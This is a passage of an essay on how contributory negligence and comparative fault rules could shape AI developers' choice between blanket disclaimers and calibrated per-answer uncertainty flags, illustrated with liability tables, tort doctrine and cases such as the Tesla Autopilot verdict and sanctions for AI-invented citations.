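# Contributory negligence and the design of AI uncertainty signals

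## How courts divide fault and what an uncertainty signal is

A woman who takes a blood thinner asks an AI chatbot whether she can safely add a common painkiller. She reads that she can, takes both, and ends up in hospital with internal bleeding. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $100,000. She had not read the leaflet in the painkiller's box, which warns against this combination, or the small print under the chat window, which warns that the chatbot can make mistakes.

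If a user sues the company that built a chatbot over a wrong answer, the company will reply that she should have checked it. This defense is called contributory negligence. Under this rule, a court may reduce or refuse an injured person's compensation because of their own carelessness. Does the rule lead developers to post general disclaimers instead of building signals that show users which answers are likely to be wrong? If so, which liability rules would reward developers for building the more useful signals?

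### Negligence and the claimant's own share

Her claim would probably rest on negligence, the part of the law of civil wrongs (tort law) that deals with harm through carelessness. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how people divide blame for harm involving generative AI, list what an American claimant generally has to show: a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. In her case that means that the developer owed her reasonable care and fell short of it, that she would not have taken the pills but for the answer, that the developer could have foreseen an injury of this kind, and that she suffered a real loss. The second step is a serious hurdle. One wrong answer does not prove carelessness, since a careful developer's system will also get some answers wrong. (She might bring a product liability claim as well, and some states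 treat the claimant's fault differently there.)

If she proves all of it, the court looks at her own conduct, and the outcome depends a great deal on where she lives.

The harshest rule goes back to *Butterfield v. Forrester*, which the English Court of King's Bench decided in 1809. A man repairing his house in Derby had put a pole across part of the road, and another man, riding fast, hit it and fell. A witness testified that the pole was still visible from a hundred yards. Lord Ellenborough held that a rider could recover damages only if the obstruction was the defendant's fault and there was "no want of ordinary care to avoid it" on the rider's side. The rider could not show that he had taken ordinary care, so he recovered nothing.

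Van Dongen and Verdam (2016), in *The Development of the Concept of Contributory Negligence in English Common Law*, trace the defence to this judgment, although it never used the words "contributory negligence". In its strict form the rule is a complete bar, so any carelessness by the claimant defeats the claim, even if the defendant behaved far worse. They collect several possible reasons why lawyers accepted this so readily. Judges tended to look for the one proximate cause of each injury, and they had no satisfactory method for splitting the damages from a single harm. They may also have distrusted juries that favoured claimants, and wanted to limit the liabilities of growing industries.

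Courts soon found ways around it. Juries sometimes overlooked small lapses by the claimant, and some judges began to ask whether the claimant had "substantially contributed" to the accident. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a wagon driver ran over a donkey that its owner had left on the highway. The owner won despite his own carelessness, and the case became the leading authority for placing the loss on whoever had the last opportunity to avoid it. Maryland still has a version of this exception, called "last clear chance". The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) describes it as a fresh opportunity for the defendant to avert the harm after both sides have been careless. The exception probably wouldn't help many chatbot users, because the developer's lapse normally comes first, when it trains and releases the system, and the user's failure to check comes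 last.

The UK Parliament's *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945* ended the complete bar in Britain. Under section 1, the claimant's fault no longer defeats the claim. Instead, the court reduces the damages to the extent it thinks "just and equitable", given the claimant's share in the responsibility. The Act sets no level of fault at which the claim fails.

American states went their own ways, and most now use some form of comparative fault, which reduces compensation by the injured person's percentage share. In its pure form the reduction is all there is: a claimant who is 99% at fault still collects 1% of the loss. Modified comparative fault works the same way up to a cut-off, usually 50% or 51%, and from there on the claimant recovers nothing. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart with updates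 to June 2026, shows which state follows which rule. Applied to the woman's $100,000 loss, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Where | She is 20% at fault | She is 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete bar | Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia, District of Columbia | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | 10 states, including California and New York | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Modified comparative fault | 35 states (10 with a 50% cut-off, 25 with 51%) | $80,000 | $0 |

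The two cut-offs give different results at exactly 50% fault, where she would get nothing in Georgia and $50,000 in Texas. The table leaves out some exceptions. South Dakota lets claimants recover only if their own negligence was slight. Michigan, which the table counts among the 51% states, bars only non-economic damages, such as those for pain and suffering, once the claimant passes the cut-off. The claimant could still recover a reduced amount for bills and lost wages. The District of Columbia has exempted pedestrians and cyclists from the complete bar since 2016, and Crenshaw explains in *Fault Lines* that North Carolina has its own doctrines that soften it.

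The important figure for a developer is how much money each additional percentage point of user fault saves. Under pure comparative fault, each point saves the developer $1,000 of this $100,000 claim. Under a 50% cut-off, the step from 49% to 50% saves $51,000. Under the complete bar, the first point saves the whole $100,000 and later points save nothing. A warning that makes the user look slightly more careless may therefore save the developer very little or the entire claim, depending on the state and on how careless the user already looked.

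Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, gives both sides of the argument over cut-offs in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). The argument for them is that at some point a person is responsible for their own harm. The argument against them is that any strict threshold is arbitrary and creates what she calls a "knife-edge problem", in which a claimant who is 49.9% at fault may collect a large sum and one who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing.

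Some state legislatures have recently replaced pure comparative fault with a cut-off that bars claimants from recovering anything if their share of the fault is too high. Florida did so in March 2023 for most negligence claims. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 431* (2025) made the same change from January 2026 and requires judges to instruct juries on the rule's effect, so jurors will know that a claimant found 51% at fault gets nothing. New York followed in 2026, but the National Law Review notes that its change reaches only motor vehicle cases, so pure comparative fault still applies when a New Yorker sues over a chatbot's answer.

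### When the user is hurt, and when someone else is

So far the user and the injured person have been the same. Now suppose the woman's father takes the blood thinner. She asks the chatbot on his behalf and gives him the painkiller, and he bleeds. He had no reason to doubt her and did nothing careless. Her failure to read the leaflet no longer counts against the claim, because the claim is his, but it makes her a possible defendant alongside the developer.

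The chatbot itself cannot be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues stress that an AI system is not a legal person, so it can neither bear legally relevant fault nor pay anyone. All of the fault must be assigned to people and companies. Besides the developer and the user, these may include a deployer, which is a business that offers the system to the public, such as a pharmacy chain with a chatbot on its website. Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to settle their shares mostly by contract. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between the two directly, but only in certain claims under the state's anti-discrimination law.

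Suppose the jury puts 60% of the fault on the daughter and 40% on the developer, and the father's loss is again $100,000. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer pays $40,000. If the daughter has no money, the father cannot recover the other $60,000. Under joint and several liability, he may collect the full $100,000 from either defendant, and he will naturally pick the one with money. The developer can then usually try to recover $60,000 from the daughter through a contribution claim. If she cannot pay, the developer bears that loss.

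A third arrangement makes a defendant liable for the whole sum only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 51%, a developer at 40% owes $40,000, while a developer at 55% could owe all $100,000. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, last updated June 2026), 29 states use some such threshold, 14 have only several liability, and 7 keep pure joint and several liability.

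Those seven include Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, the four states that keep the complete bar. In a Maryland case where the user was 60% to blame and the developer 40%, the developer owes nothing if the user was injured. If her father was injured instead, the developer may have to pay the full $100,000, even though the developer's conduct, the wrong answer and the user's carelessness are the same.

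In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and was looking for it on the floor when the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled separately with the victims' side. In August 2025, a federal jury put 67% of the fault on him and 33% on Tesla. According to CBT News, the award against Tesla was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla has since appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups support reversal in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides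 v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*.

Autopilot steers a car rather than answering questions, but the jury had to divide fault in the same way, between a person who relied too much on an automated system and the company that made it. The jury assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver, but Tesla still faced a very large judgment because the people suing were bystanders. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that the case is unusual because most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. A driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing in most states. On a $100,000 loss, that driver would get $33,000 under pure comparative fault and nothing under either of the other rules.

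User carelessness thus helps a developer most when the user is also the victim. The incentive to rely on disclaimers, if there is one, should therefore be strongest when people ask a chatbot about their own health, money or legal position. When a third party is hurt, a careless user reliably helps the developer only where liability is several. Under other rules, the benefit depends on whether the user can pay, or on whether the user's share of fault pushes the developer's share below a threshold.

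### Disclaimers and uncertainty signals

The rider in Derby could have seen the pole at a hundred yards, but a chatbot's wrong answer is much harder to spot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that language models can present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident wording as fact. Whether a user took ordinary care must therefore depend partly on what the developer showed them.

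The easiest warning to add is a general disclaimer that is the same for every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes." The disclaimer is true, but it applies equally to an answer about a painkiller and an answer about the capital of France, so it doesn't help the reader choose which one to check.

An uncertainty signal indicates how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. One form is hedging, which expresses uncertainty in words, such as "I'm not sure, but I think you can take these two together." Hedging fits naturally into conversation, but it is vague, and two readers may interpret "not sure" differently. Another form is a numerical confidence score, such as "Confidence: 70%," which, unlike a phrase, can be tested against results. About 70% of all answers with that score should turn out to be right. This agreement between stated confidence and results is called calibration.

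A flag marks an answer that the user should check, with a message such as "Check this answer with a pharmacist before acting on it." It often depends on a score that the user never sees and a cut-off that someone at the company chose. If the company flags more answers, it will catch more errors but also send more people to the pharmacist unnecessarily. How many errors it can catch for a given number of unnecessary checks depends on the signal's resolution, which is how well the signal separates answers that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

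A user cannot tell from the wording alone whether a message is an uncertainty signal or a disclaimer. If a chatbot attaches the pharmacist sentence to every answer about medicines, the sentence shows that the topic is medical but does not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones, so among medical answers it works as a disclaimer. "I'm not sure, but" is also a disclaimer when a model opens every reply with it.

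These messages are all meant to reduce over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues report that over-reliance is commonly defined as adopting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. They treat it as a behavior, distinct from the feeling of trust, and give the example of a programmer who accepts generated code with security holes despite having the expertise to act differently. The first half of that definition is too broad for legal purposes, because someone who acts on the one wrong answer from a source that is right 999 times in 1,000 is unlucky but not necessarily careless. Over-reliance is better defined as relying on an AI output more than its reliability justifies. This ties the user's fault to what the user could have known about reliability, which is information that a good signal provides and a disclaimer does not.

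Ibrahim and colleagues also report research in which people's over-reliance on AI varied with whether such indicators were present. They add that language models in 2025 could not reliably express uncertainty, although several methods of estimating it had shown promise.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show the difference between a disclaimer and a flag. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 consequential answers, meaning ones people will act on, and 500 of them are wrong. Each wrong answer costs $1,000 if someone acts on it. (Real losses vary enormously, and the woman's was $100,000, but a single figure keeps the sums simple.) If people act on every answer, the total loss is $500,000.

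One version of the chatbot puts the same disclaimer on all 10,000 answers. Another version flags 1,000 answers for checking. Those 1,000 contain 400 of the 500 errors, and the other 9,000 contain the remaining 100.

| Group of answers | Number | Wrong | Share wrong | Average loss per answer if acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, with a disclaimer | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | $50 |
| Flagged answers | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | $400 |
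| Unflagged answers | 9,000 | 100 | about 1.1% | about $11 |

The model makes the same 500 mistakes with or without flags, but flags help users find more of them with the same amount of checking. If checking a wrong answer always exposes the error, users who see only the disclaimer and check 1,000 answers at random will find about 50 errors, while users who check the 1,000 flagged answers will find 400. Finding 400 by random checking would take about 8,000 checks. If users check every flagged answer and act on all the rest, the total loss falls from $500,000 to $100,000, plus whatever the checking costs them.

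The last column shows the cost, in time and money, below which a check is worth making. That limit is $50 when the user has only a disclaimer to go on, $400 for a flagged answer, and about $11 for an unflagged one. A phone call to a pharmacist that costs the user $100 of working time would be worth making for a flagged answer, but not if the user had only a disclaimer.

The flagging system has two weaknesses. Of the 1,000 flagged answers, 600 are right, so most checks find no error, and users may tire of making them. The system also leaves 100 wrong answers unflagged. The disclaimer gives all 500 people who receive a wrong answer the same notice that it might be wrong. With flags, 400 of them get a specific warning, but the other 100 see no flag and may well take its absence as a reason not to check.

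## The case for holding careless users partly responsible

The case for holding careless users partly responsible can start from the fact that an uncertainty flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it. The developer can take some precautions against a wrong answer, but only the user can take others, so a rule that puts no pressure on users may lead them to take too little care.

### Accidents that both sides can prevent

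Economists have a standard model of this problem. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident costs the victim $100, and both the injurer and the victim can make it less likely. Taking care costs the injurer $3 and the victim $2.

| Who takes care | Chance of an accident | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15% | $15 | $0 | $15 |
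| Victim only | 12% | $12 | $2 | $14 |
| Injurer only | 10% | $10 | $3 | $13 |
| Both | 6% | $6 | $5 | $11 |

The total cost of precautions and accidents is lowest when both the injurer and the victim take care. Under strict liability with no defense, the injurer pays for every accident, whatever either side did. The injurer will spend $3 to cut the expected payout from $15 to $10, but the victim will spend nothing because someone else pays for the accident, so the total stays at $13. With a defense of contributory negligence, a victim who skips the $2 precaution bears an expected loss of $10, so the victim takes the precaution. The injurer still pays when a careful victim is hurt, so the injurer still spends $3 to cut the expected payout from $12 to $6, and the total falls to $11.

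In the 1960s, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi began the systematic study of how liability rules change behavior. According to Shavell, Brown's *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973) was the first to prove that rules of this kind lead both sides to take the right amount of care. William Landes and Richard Posner later proposed that common-law liability grew out of judges' efforts to use resources efficiently. In many of these models the victim is a stranger to the injurer, as a cyclist is to a driver, but a chatbot user is a customer. Daughety and Reinganum reach the same result for products. They find that consumers take too little care if the firm pays for all the harm, and that a contributory negligence defense corrects this.

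The model supports the defense less than it first seems to. Victims stop taking care under strict liability, but a chatbot user will usually have to prove negligence. A developer that takes due care then pays nothing, so users bear the losses from its remaining errors and already have a reason to check. Shavell therefore calls the defense a "superfluous addition to the negligence rule" for making victims careful. But if some injurers are careless, victims may count on compensation and take less care, which the defense discourages. This exception probably applies to AI, since nobody can assume that every developer takes due care. Even so, the model doesn't favor the complete bar over comparative fault, because both lead to the same behavior as long as courts set the standards of care correctly.

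The incentive should also be weaker for bodily injury than for financial loss, because no award fully makes up for internal bleeding. The woman on blood thinners had a strong reason to avoid bleeding whatever her state's negligence law, which she probably didn't know.

Calabresi also proposed a simpler idea, the cheapest cost avoider, which places the loss on whoever could have prevented it at the least expense. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin uses this idea to support placing more responsibility on developers. Htin argues that making a model easier to interpret costs its developer much less than oversight costs all the downstream users put together. That may well be true, but Shavell points out that the idea suits accidents that either party could prevent alone. A chatbot's wrong answers rarely fit that description, because preventing harm takes both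 a developer to flag the uncertain answer and a user to check it, for example by calling a pharmacist.

### The Hand test with a $20 check

One way to decide how much checking the law should expect is Judge Learned Hand's formula for negligence, from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by its size, L. Courts rarely calculate this. Shavell thinks they weigh risk against burden by a rough sense of fairness, and that the results are roughly what the formula would give.

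For the same 10,000 answers, suppose that each time someone acts on a wrong one, the loss is $1,000, and that a check costs $20 and always exposes an error.

| What the user sees | P | P × L | Is a $20 check worth it? | Smallest loss that justifies the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer only | 5% | $50 | Yes | $400 |
| A flag | 40% | $400 | Yes | $50 |
| No flag, on a chatbot that uses flags | about 1.1% | about $11 | No | $1,800 |

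Acting on an answer without checking it is therefore careless in the first two rows and reasonable in the third, because carelessness depends on what the user saw on the screen. If 500 people act on wrong answers under a disclaimer, all 500 were careless. If the chatbot uses flags instead, the 400 who ignored a flag were careless, and the 100 who saw no flag acted reasonably.

Flags also make it cheaper to be careful. With a disclaimer, users who follow the test check all 10,000 answers, which costs $200,000 and catches every error. With flags, they check only the 1,000 flagged answers, for $20,000, and lose $100,000 to errors that had no flag. They skip the other 9,000 because checking them would cost $180,000 and save only $100,000. Their total cost is $120,000, which is $80,000 less than with the disclaimer, even though they lose more to errors. This comparison is generous to the disclaimer,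 because it assumes that users who see one will actually check all 10,000 answers.

One side's duty often depends on what the other side can do to prevent the harm. Shavell's example is a cyclist who hits a car door as it opens. Most of us don't expect cyclists to ride slowly enough to stop for any door, because the person getting out can easily look first. In the same way, how much care a court should expect of a chatbot user depends partly on how easily the developer could have marked the risky answers.

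### Stakes, fairness and autonomy

The last column of the table matters because losses vary from user to user, and the user often knows more about them than the developer does. Someone who asks for the usual dose of a painkiller may not mention a damaged liver. The woman in the example did mention her blood thinner, and her question suggests that she suspected a danger. With $100,000 at stake, even an unflagged answer carries an expected loss of about $1,100, more than fifty times the cost of the check. If she had some idea of how serious the harm could be, the absence of a flag would not have excused her.

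Fairness is another reason to consider the user's conduct. If developers fully compensate people who ignored a clear flag, they will probably recover some of the money by charging all users more, including careful ones. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, objects to a system in which professionals can "disclaim their duties of care by buying a fancier computer" and leave the manufacturer to pay. This objection is strongest when a doctor or financial adviser harms someone else. A user who hurts only herself has wronged nobody, so the fairness argument in her case is only about who should pay for the harm her carelessness caused.

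The argument from autonomy is that an adult may sensibly prefer a quick, free and fairly reliable answer to a slow and expensive one, and that developers may stop offering the quick answer if the law makes them bear the whole cost of that choice. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that discusses safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that has to pay whenever a user is harmed by using that information has a reason to make the model "clam up" more often than is good for users. The same applies to a chatbot that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. Ramakrishnan treats clear malfunctions differently, and finds it plausible that a developer should pay without proof of fault when a health chatbot invents plainly inaccurate information.

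Ramakrishnan, however, is arguing against strict liability. An ordinary negligence rule already protects a developer that had good reason to let its model answer, even if courts never reduce a claim because the user was careless. The autonomy argument is therefore a reason not to make developers pay for every harm, but it is much less relevant to how far a user's carelessness should reduce what a careless developer owes.

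### What courts expect of lawyers

Judges have already dealt with many careless AI users in their own courtrooms. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, and some lawyers have cited these in briefs. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a lawyer had used AI to draft much or all of a reply brief and had failed to verify it. The court also found that she was not forthcoming when it ordered her to explain herself.

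The Sixth Circuit explained in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) that it requires verification because lawyers have "duties of competence and candor that apply no matter the tools attorneys use," as quoted in *A Ceaseless Struggle* from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Using a reputable tool does not excuse a lawyer either. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Pennsylvania sanctioned a lawyer over eight fake citations, although they came from one of the leading legal research tools.

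These rulings fit the Hand test well. A lawyer can check a case in minutes using a citator, a database that tracks decisions and how later courts have treated them. This check should expose almost any invented case. In an Oregon dispute over a family winery, the lawyers' briefs contained 15 fake citations and eight fabricated quotations. According to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the court found that the lawyers had taken no steps to verify the citations with a conventional citator.

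A court might not expect as much of a patient. The judges were enforcing duties that lawyers owe to courts, not dividing a loss between a lawyer and an AI company. The lawyers also had the training and tools to make the check they skipped. Still, the rulings suggest that judges have little patience with people who rely on a fluent answer when an easy, reliable check is available.

### Users who cannot recognize a wrong answer

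The view is weakest when no such check exists. Selbst distinguishes AI systems that copy human abilities from those that go beyond them. If a system mistakes a dog for a crosswalk, anyone watching can see the error. But if a system suggests a rare disease that a doctor had not considered, the doctor may have no principled basis for accepting or rejecting it, and may discover a mistake only when the patient is harmed. Selbst argues that if using the system was reasonable in the first place, the law cannot blame the doctor for missing an error that no human could detect, because that would turn negligence into strict liability.

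This claim uses foreseeability in an unusual sense. Selbst accepts that existing doctrine would probably treat the harm as foreseeable, because a wrong diagnosis is the kind of harm to expect from a diagnostic tool. The doctor knows that some of the tool's answers will be wrong but cannot tell which ones. Selbst worries that patients will then go uncompensated, because the doctor who used the system was not careless. When the user is also the victim, the same reasoning helps the user's claim, because a user who could not have detected the error was not careless, and the developer's contributory negligence defense therefore fails.

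Htin makes a similar point with the Hand formula. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumors that doctors cannot see, the burden of verifying its output by eye approaches infinity. Most chatbot answers are easier to check than that, but an imperfect check is worth less than the table assumes. Under a disclaimer, a $20 check is worth making only if it would expose at least 40% of the wrong answers, since 40% of $50 is $20. For a flagged answer, it needs to expose only 5%. A layperson who simply rereads the answer, or asks the chatbot whether it is sure, may not catch 40% of the wrong answers.

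The developer may know the 5% error rate, but the user generally doesn't. "Can make mistakes" is true of a chatbot that is wrong once in ten answers and of one that is wrong once in ten thousand. At the lower rate, the expected loss on a $1,000 decision is 10 cents, so skipping a $20 check would not be careless. A court that applies the Hand test fairly has to use the error rate that the user could reasonably have believed, and a disclaimer gives the user almost no information about that rate.

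People often don't check an automated system's output even when they could. Automation bias is the tendency to trust such systems too much, even when evidence contradicts them. Htin describes a 2016 study in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Although the robot had malfunctioned earlier, every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. It is hard to call any one person unusually careless for a mistake that everyone makes.

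According to Selbst, courts could either demand exceptional vigilance from anyone who uses such a system, which would discourage people from using it, or accept that a reasonable person need not do what psychology suggests the average person cannot do. Selbst also cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Contributory negligence could put chatbot users in that position if jurors judge them by how obvious the error looks after the injury.

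Defenders of user responsibility can reply that the standard of care varies with expertise. Courts compare a doctor with a competent doctor, and an ordinary adult with an ordinary careful adult. Under the Hand test, training makes a check less burdensome and more likely to succeed. A pharmacist who reads that the painkiller is safe with a blood thinner should see the mistake immediately and without effort. The woman in the example could not be expected to see it, but she could have read the leaflet or called a pharmacist, and neither would have required her to judge the chatbot's answer herself. A court can therefore find her careless without assuming she should have known more about drugs.

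This answers much of Selbst's objection for users who can easily consult a reliable source. It is a weaker answer for people who turn to a chatbot because they can't afford the alternative. The law also makes little allowance for individual weakness, and Selbst notes that the reasonable-person standard binds even people too inept to meet it. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice, with $1,000 at stake, and the only reliable check is a $300 consultation with a lawyer. If the answer comes with a disclaimer, the expected loss is $50, so relying on it is reasonable. If it carries a flag, the expected loss is $400, and by Hand's formula the tenant should pay for the consultation, assuming they can find the money.

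## The case that user fault rewards disclaimers over calibration

Under the Hand test, a user is careless to ignore a flag but usually not to act on an unflagged answer. That is fair to users, but it may lead a developer that cares only about its legal bills to leave flags out, even though they would prevent most of the injuries. If the chatbot carries only a disclaimer, the developer can argue that all 500 people who receive a wrong answer should have checked it. Adding flags strengthens its defense against the 400 who saw one but removes most of its defense against the other 100.

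### What each choice costs the developer

A disclaimer takes almost no effort, since a company can write one sentence, show it with every answer, and put a longer version in its terms of service. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six AI services from November 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of the six companies gave any assurance of accuracy, and all six disclaimed warranties, even to paying customers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes some of the wording. Anthropic puts use of its services "solely at your own risk," and OpenAI warns that output may not accurately reflect real people, places or facts. Such disclaimers apply to every error the system makes, including kinds of error the company hasn't anticipated.

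Flags are more expensive than disclaimers. The developer has to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. One way is to generate the answer several times and compare the results, which multiplies the computing cost. Staff then have to test the estimates against known answers, choose a cut-off, and do it all again when the model changes. Some customers may also find the flags annoying or take them as a sign of a weak product.

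Flags also create a legal risk for the company. A user who has learned that a chatbot marks its doubtful answers will take an unmarked answer as safe. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) makes a similar point about whole products, that an organization advertising its AI tool as dependable encourages people to assume someone has already verified the answers. This supports a claim about single answers only indirectly, but a lawyer for the woman on blood thinners would argue that she had no reason to call a pharmacist because she saw no flag. If the chatbot had shown only a disclaimer, the company could answer that it had warned her.

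The developer may also worry about what its own records would reveal. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a stage called discovery. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, suggests that courts could make AI companies hand over information about design, training and testing even when they claim it as a trade secret. The proposal is meant to help injured people, who otherwise know very little about the system that harmed them, but it would also give a company a reason to keep fewer records. Suppose the system had estimated a 62% chance that the painkiller answer was right, and the company flagged only answers below 60%. The woman's lawyer could then show the jury that the company's own software had estimated a 38% chance of error and that the company had not told her.

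A company that never calculates a score has no such number to hand over, but the woman could still argue that a careful developer would have measured the risk. Scores can also help the defense. If the answer had scored 99%, the company would have good evidence that showing it without a flag was reasonable.

### The developer's bill with and without flags

How much these incentives matter depends on how users behave and how juries divide fault. The figures below are assumptions about both.

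Suppose users who see only a disclaimer check one answer in ten, at random. They catch 50 of the 500 errors and act on the other 450. Now suppose the chatbot uses flags, and users check three out of every four flagged answers and none of the rest. They then act on 100 flagged errors and all 100 unflagged ones. At $1,000 per error, flags reduce the total harm from $450,000 to $200,000. Users also make fewer checks, 750 instead of 1,000.

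Suppose also that every injured user sues and proves that the developer was negligent. Juries put 40% of the fault on the developer when the user saw a disclaimer, 10% when the user ignored a flag, and 90% when there was no flag on a chatbot that uses them. Under pure comparative fault, the developer then pays these amounts:

| What the user saw | Errors acted on | Total loss | Developer's share | Developer pays |
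|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer only | 450 | $450,000 | 40% | $180,000 |
| A flag, which the user ignored | 100 | $100,000 | 10% | $10,000 |
| No flag, on a chatbot that uses flags | 100 | $100,000 | 90% | $90,000 |

The developer pays $180,000 with a disclaimer and $100,000 with flags, so flags save it $80,000. The flags prevent $250,000 of harm, but the other $170,000 of that benefit goes to users, who would otherwise have borne those losses. If the flags cost $150,000 to build and run, they prevent far more harm than they cost, but the developer would lose $70,000 by adding them. It will build them only if they cost less than $80,000.

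In states with harsher rules for claimants, flags increase the developer's bill:

| Rule | Bill with a disclaimer | Bill with flags | Effect of flags on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $180,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 lower |
| Modified comparative fault, 50% cut-off | $0 | $90,000 | $90,000 higher |
| Complete bar | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 higher |

With a 50% cut-off, users who saw only the disclaimer recover nothing, because they are 60% at fault. Those who ignored a flag are 90% at fault and also recover nothing. Users who saw no flag are only 10% at fault, so they recover $90,000 in total. The flags therefore prevent more than half of the harm but raise the developer's liability from zero to $90,000.

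The $100,000 figure in the last row of the table rests on a different assumption, that courts find users blameless when they act on an unflagged answer. Under the complete bar, a user with even 10% of the fault would recover nothing, so the developer would pay nothing with or without flags. The Hand test supports treating users as blameless when $1,000 is at stake, but a court could still blame someone like the woman in the example, who stood to lose far more.

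Pure comparative fault does not always favor flags either. The developer pays $100,000 with flags and its share of $450,000 with a disclaimer, so the two amounts are equal when its share is about 22%. If juries usually assign less than 22% of the fault to a developer that posted a disclaimer, flags will increase what it pays in every state.

The developer's bill also depends on how many errors the flags catch. In the example, they mark 80% of the errors. Suppose a developer's first attempt marks only 40%, or 200 of the 500, and users still ignore a quarter of the flags. They act on 50 flagged errors and 300 unflagged ones, so the harm falls from $450,000 to $350,000. But under pure comparative fault the developer's bill rises from $180,000 to $275,000, because it now pays $900 for each of the 300 errors it failed to mark.

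With these fault shares, flags reduce total harm if they mark more than about 13% of the errors, but they reduce the developer's bill only if they mark more than about 62%. A system between those figures helps users but costs the developer money. This is a serious problem if developers have to start with weak signals and improve them through use. With a 50% cut-off, flags can't lower the bill however many errors they mark, because the bill is zero without them, and every injury from an unmarked error adds to it.

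Most people who lose $1,000 will not sue. If only one in ten does, the saving under pure comparative fault shrinks from $80,000 to $8,000, and the penalty under the 50% cut-off shrinks from $90,000 to $9,000. Liability gives the developer little reason either to build flags or to avoid them. Either incentive is probably stronger for medical and financial advice, where a single claim may be large enough for a lawyer to take.

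### Warnings in place of safer products

Lawyers argued about this problem long before chatbots existed. According to comment j of the 1965 *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, when a product carries an adequate warning, "the seller may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded," so a product that is safe if the buyer follows the warning is not defective. Some courts took this to mean that a manufacturer who gave an adequate warning had no further duty to make the product safer.

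Howard Latin attacked this reading in a 1994 article, *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations*. Hanson and Kysar (1999) describe his argument in detail in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*. In Latin's view, comment j assumes that buyers read every warning, understand it and calculate the risk correctly. He proposed a different model, "Mistake and Momentary Inattention," in which some people cannot read the warning and others are overwhelmed by the number of warnings they see. Those who do read it may forget it by the tenth time they use the product, or may believe they are too careful to get hurt.

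One of his points applies especially well to chatbots. Most uses of a product end safely, and people generalize from their own experience, so they come to expect the next use to be safe too. In the running example, a user who acts on ten answers has about a 60% chance of meeting no errors, and so of seeing the disclaimer ten times without needing it.

In *The Puzzle of Comment j*, Owen (2004) argues that the courts misread the note. He says it covers only products whose dangers nobody can design away, such as alcohol, tobacco and prescription drugs, and that makers of ordinary products must still remove substantial hazards when they reasonably can. Some of the chatbot's 500 errors are unavoidable too, but that doesn't explain why the developer failed to mark the 400 it could have identified.

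W. Kip Viscusi, an economist, answered Latin in an article. He accepted that people often fail to read warnings, misunderstand them and overrate their own ability to avoid harm. But he argued that when a warning doesn't work, the fault lies with that warning and is no reason to give up on warnings in general. He also thought that people tend to overestimate small risks, and that warnings leave them free to decide which risks to take. Hanson and Kysar are not convinced by the last point, because a manufacturer that has to pay for injuries can still sell a risky product if customers value it enough to cover the cost.

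Viscusi defends warnings, but his argument also supports the case against blanket disclaimers quite well. He observed that manufacturers are liable for warning too little but not for warning too much, so they keep adding warnings and the important ones get lost. A disclaimer on all 10,000 answers is an extreme case of this. Latin's position only partly supports flags, because a flag is still a warning, and a hurried user can ignore it for most of the reasons Latin lists. He would presumably prefer a chatbot that made fewer mistakes.

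### People who take the blame for machines

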